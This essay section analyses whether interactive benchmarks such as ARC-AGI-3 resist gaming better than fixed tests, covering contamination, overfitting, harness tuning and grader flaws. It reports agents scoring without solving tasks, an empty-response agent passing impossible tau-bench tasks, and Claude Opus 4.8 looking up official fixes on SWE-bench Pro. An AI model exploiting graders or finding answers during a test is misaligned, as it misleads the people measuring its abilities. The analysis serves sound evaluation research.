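*ARC-AGI-3* separates the moves a player needs to explore a game from those needed to win once the rules are clear. A system that already knows similar games can skip much of the exploration and so score higher than a newcomer who learns just as fast. ARC Prize reports that Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline on average. This may be because Astra learned the games very quickly or because it already knew similar ones.

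Penalizing moves can also discourage useful experiments. DiG-bench limits the number of steps on each level but gives no credit for using fewer, and many of its games have a practice mode where steps do not count towards the limit. On levels that both people and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49. But Gemini lost most of the games, so efficiency on completed levels was a poor measure of the difference between Gemini and people.

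### What a record of moves can show

*TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game for language models, allows move-by-move checks for rule violations. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 separately reviewed 270 tournament games played by the three top-ranked models, and wrote programs that compared the players' orders with the recorded state of the game. They found no violations of rules such as those on resources, movement and attack range. None of the 19,925 attack orders aimed at a target the player could not see. The replays are public, so anyone can repeat the check.

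A record like this can show that a player broke no rules, but not whether its developer had trained it on the game. The number of experiments the player made may still be a clue. When Gemini had the rules of the DiG-bench games, it almost stopped using the practice mode. A model that wins a supposedly unfamiliar game with hardly any experiments has probably encountered a similar game before. Organisers could check for this by counting exploratory moves, at least until developers trained their models to make unnecessary ones.

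Fixed tests also leave evidence if the organisers can read the model's reasoning. Gemini 3's reasoning on a fixed puzzle suggested that it had learned ARC's colour code. Interactive tests of closed models lack some of the best evidence, because the Provider Adapter harness carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read.

### Flaws in the environment and the grader

Giving a system more ways to act can give it ways to earn points without doing the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take many steps. They checked whether a system could complete each task only if it had the ability being tested, and whether the grader awarded points only for completed tasks. Seven benchmarks had flaws in the first respect and seven in the second.

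The clearest example of flawed grading in an interactive test is the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the grader marked doing nothing as correct on these tasks. An agent that always returned an empty response scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, reduced the overestimation of performance by 33 percentage points.

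Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used an automated auditor on ten agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. They found 219 flaws, mostly because the benchmarks relied on or exposed something that the tested system could reach. Exploiting these flaws requires neither a leak nor training on the test. Repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10% on four of the benchmarks. The benchmarks' published scores may still be valid, because the audit did not check whether each model had exploited the flaws.

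*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) adds that an agent can become contaminated during the test, so a private test set blocks only one route to an inflated score. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 often looked up the official fix.

Agent benchmarks are not more faulty than fixed tests in every respect. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI auditor examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks:

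| Type of benchmark | Tasks with a major flaw |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 20.6% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |

The auditor sometimes raises false alarms, so the true shares may be lower. A major flaw here means one that makes a task unsolvable, which usually lowers scores instead of raising them. The formats differ in what causes their flaws. Question sets rarely have environment flaws, and their usual faults are unclear questions and wrong answer keys.

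Environments also need upkeep. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which studies repairs to the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, warns that a task relying on a live online service can become easier or harder after passing an audit.

ARC-AGI-3 avoids most of these dangers because its interface is narrow. Under official conditions, a model can only submit moves and has no access to the game's code or the scoring program. TextCraft accepts only structured orders for the same reason. Interactive tests that give a system a whole computer need much more protection. When Battleday and colleagues tested agents with coding tools, they ran each one in an isolated container that could reach only a single session of the game.

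### Separating interaction from the other changes

ARC-AGI-3 differed from ARC-AGI-2 in several ways at once, and a fixed test could have copied most of them:

| Change | Could a fixed test adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Hiding most of the tasks (110 of 135 games) | Yes |
| Making the hidden tasks unlike the public ones | Yes |
| Scoring by efficiency | Partly |
| Letting the system choose its own experiments | No |

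ARC Prize could have published 25 easy grid puzzles and hidden a few hundred based on other kinds of rules. That would have made it harder to train on puzzles resembling the hidden ones, without using games. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) lists other defences that ordinary benchmarks already use, including regularly replacing tasks and using software to generate new variations.

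A fixed test can also reward efficiency to some extent. It could, for instance, show the example grids one at a time and give more credit to a system that finds the rule after two than to one that needs four. This would measure how much evidence a system needs, but not how well it decides which evidence to look for. Battleday and colleagues consider that ability the main thing that tests with fixed examples miss.

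Interaction alone therefore mostly improves what the test measures. Choosing good experiments is an important ability, so a test that requires it measures general intelligence better, even if it is just as easy to game. The smaller leaks and the record of exploratory moves do make gaming harder, but neither protects against it as well as a large hidden set.

No published experiment isolates the effect of interaction on gaming. A researcher could train one copy of a model on look-alike puzzles and another on an equal amount of look-alike games, then compare how much each copy's score rises on hidden tasks of the same format. *Continual-ARC* comes closest, but it studied memory gained during use instead of training.

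### Why ARC-AGI-3 fell so quickly

No system passed 85% on the fixed puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 until the benchmark was five years old, whereas scores on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months. This difference is weak evidence about the two formats, because models were improving much faster in 2026, when scores on ARC-AGI-2's fixed puzzles also rose steeply. Fast saturation does not prove gaming either, since a test that measures a real ability should saturate when models acquire it.

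Three explanations are plausible, and they predict different things:

| Main cause | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Better models | New models also do much better on unrelated new games |
| Better memory handling | The same model improves sharply when the harness keeps its reasoning, but gains less in games with a short history |
| Training on look-alike games | New models improve more on ARC-AGI-3 than on other new games |

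Memory handling raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. But it cannot explain most of the rise in scores over earlier models, because Astra was already far ahead of them under the Standard harness.

The launch scores probably also understated what models could do. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short text games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, averaging 29 steps per level against 47 for people. The same model had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. Its training data ended in January 2025, before any of the games were public, so it could not have memorised them. The two results are not directly comparable, because the text versions lost some of the spatial reasoning, the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the harness kept more of the model's reasoning. But much of the early failure seems to have come from trouble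 reading the grid and remembering earlier moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3.

If models had merely prepared for ARC-AGI-3, they should have done much less well on DiG-bench, which came out in August 2026. Its games look nothing like coloured grids, and 49 of the 70 are private. The training dates and ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from *Schema*, which also tested Astra on the public DiG-bench games:

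| Model | Training data ends | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | DiG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 0.4% | 16.7% of all 70 games |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.4% | 25.7% of all 70 games |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 30.2% | 71.4% of all 70 games |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 62.7% | 90.5% of the 21 public games |

The models that did best on ARC-AGI-3 were also far ahead on games that appeared after their training data ended. Memory is unlikely to explain their lead, because the histories of most DiG-bench games fit within a model's working memory and the basic harness keeps each model's reasoning where possible. This is good evidence that newer models are better at working out unfamiliar games in general.

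They do not rule out that the developers trained their models on look-alike games. Opus 5 and Astra are also the only models in *Schema*'s list whose training data ends after ARC-AGI-3's release in March, and no earlier model in the list scored above 7.8% on the hidden games. The dates are weak evidence, because there are only two such models and both are newer and stronger in other ways. But Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, the private set of puzzle games, which suggests that some of its gain was specific to games like ARC's.

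Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models on a vast range of game-like environments, so that many short games resemble something the models have practised. If so, the models have gained a real ability that extends to new games, though perhaps not to problems that are unlike games. This is a guess, because the companies do not publish their training environments, but it fits the results better than narrow preparation for ARC-AGI-3 does.

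Harnesses also produce a mixture of general and benchmark-specific gains. With Opus 5, the Prime Agent harness scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did no better than the basic harness on DiG-bench's hardest games. Its advantage on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from managing long histories, which matter less in DiG-bench, or from features that suit ARC's games. The gains from *Schema*'s harness did carry over to DiG-bench. With Astra at medium reasoning effort, it raised the number of public games won from 11 to 19. At maximum effort, the increase was smaller, from 19 to 21.

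Astra also did well in MazeBench, a much larger world with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to find. It collected 23 gems in about 20,700 moves using OpenAI's Codex software, and 33 in about 27,800 moves using *Schema*'s harness. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29 gems and averaged about 65,900 moves. This is further evidence of general improvement, although MazeBench is not entirely independent of ARC-AGI-3. One of MazeBench's two creators has the same name as an ARC-AGI-3 developer, Jonathan Pappas, so the benchmarks may share some design habits.

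High scores on the public games add almost nothing to this evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) hid the benchmark's name and the games' codes from the models it tested, but notes that a model might still recognise a game from its screens or how it responds.

Better models were probably the largest cause of the rise in scores, and better memory handling explains most of the final increase to 99.9%. How much training on look-alike games added is unknown. ARC Prize could learn more by rewriting some hidden games as text and testing Astra on both versions. Familiarity with ARC's format should help only on the originals. If Astra did clearly better on the originals, even though people and older models found the text versions easier, format-specific training would be the likely reason.

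### Comparing the two formats by kind of gaming

| Kind of gaming | Format that resists it better | What the resistance depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Interactive, by a small margin | Levels that models have not yet reached, or random variation |
| Task-specific overfitting | Neither | Keeping the scored tasks hidden |
| Adaptive overfitting | Usually fixed | Having many tasks and revealing few scores |
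| Domain-specific overfitting | Possibly interactive | Hidden tasks that differ from anything public |
| Tuning the harness | Fixed | Short tasks that leave the harness little to do |
| Exploiting the environment or grader | Fixed, if answers are easy to check | Keeping the system away from the grader |

Fixed tests usually resist adaptive overfitting better than interactive environments because their tasks are cheaper, so organisers can afford more of them. If a system gets half of the tasks right and each task is scored as a win or a loss, the standard error is 6.7 points on 55 interactive games and 4.6 points on 120 fixed puzzles. Keeping the best of 100 independent and equally good programs would then raise the score by about 17 points on the games and 11 on the puzzles. Partial credit for completed levels narrows the difference, but a benchmark builder who switches from puzzles to games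 still has to limit feedback more strictly.

Interactive tests are also expensive to build and run. The ARC Prize Foundation needed its own game studio and 428 hours of recorded human play to produce its 135 games. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with $2.20 per puzzle for Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-2. The models differ, but most of the gap in cost comes from the hundreds of moves in each game. A builder who only wants to prevent gaming would probably do better to spend the money on more hidden puzzles of unfamiliar kinds. Games are worth the extra cost when the builder wants to know how well a system explores.
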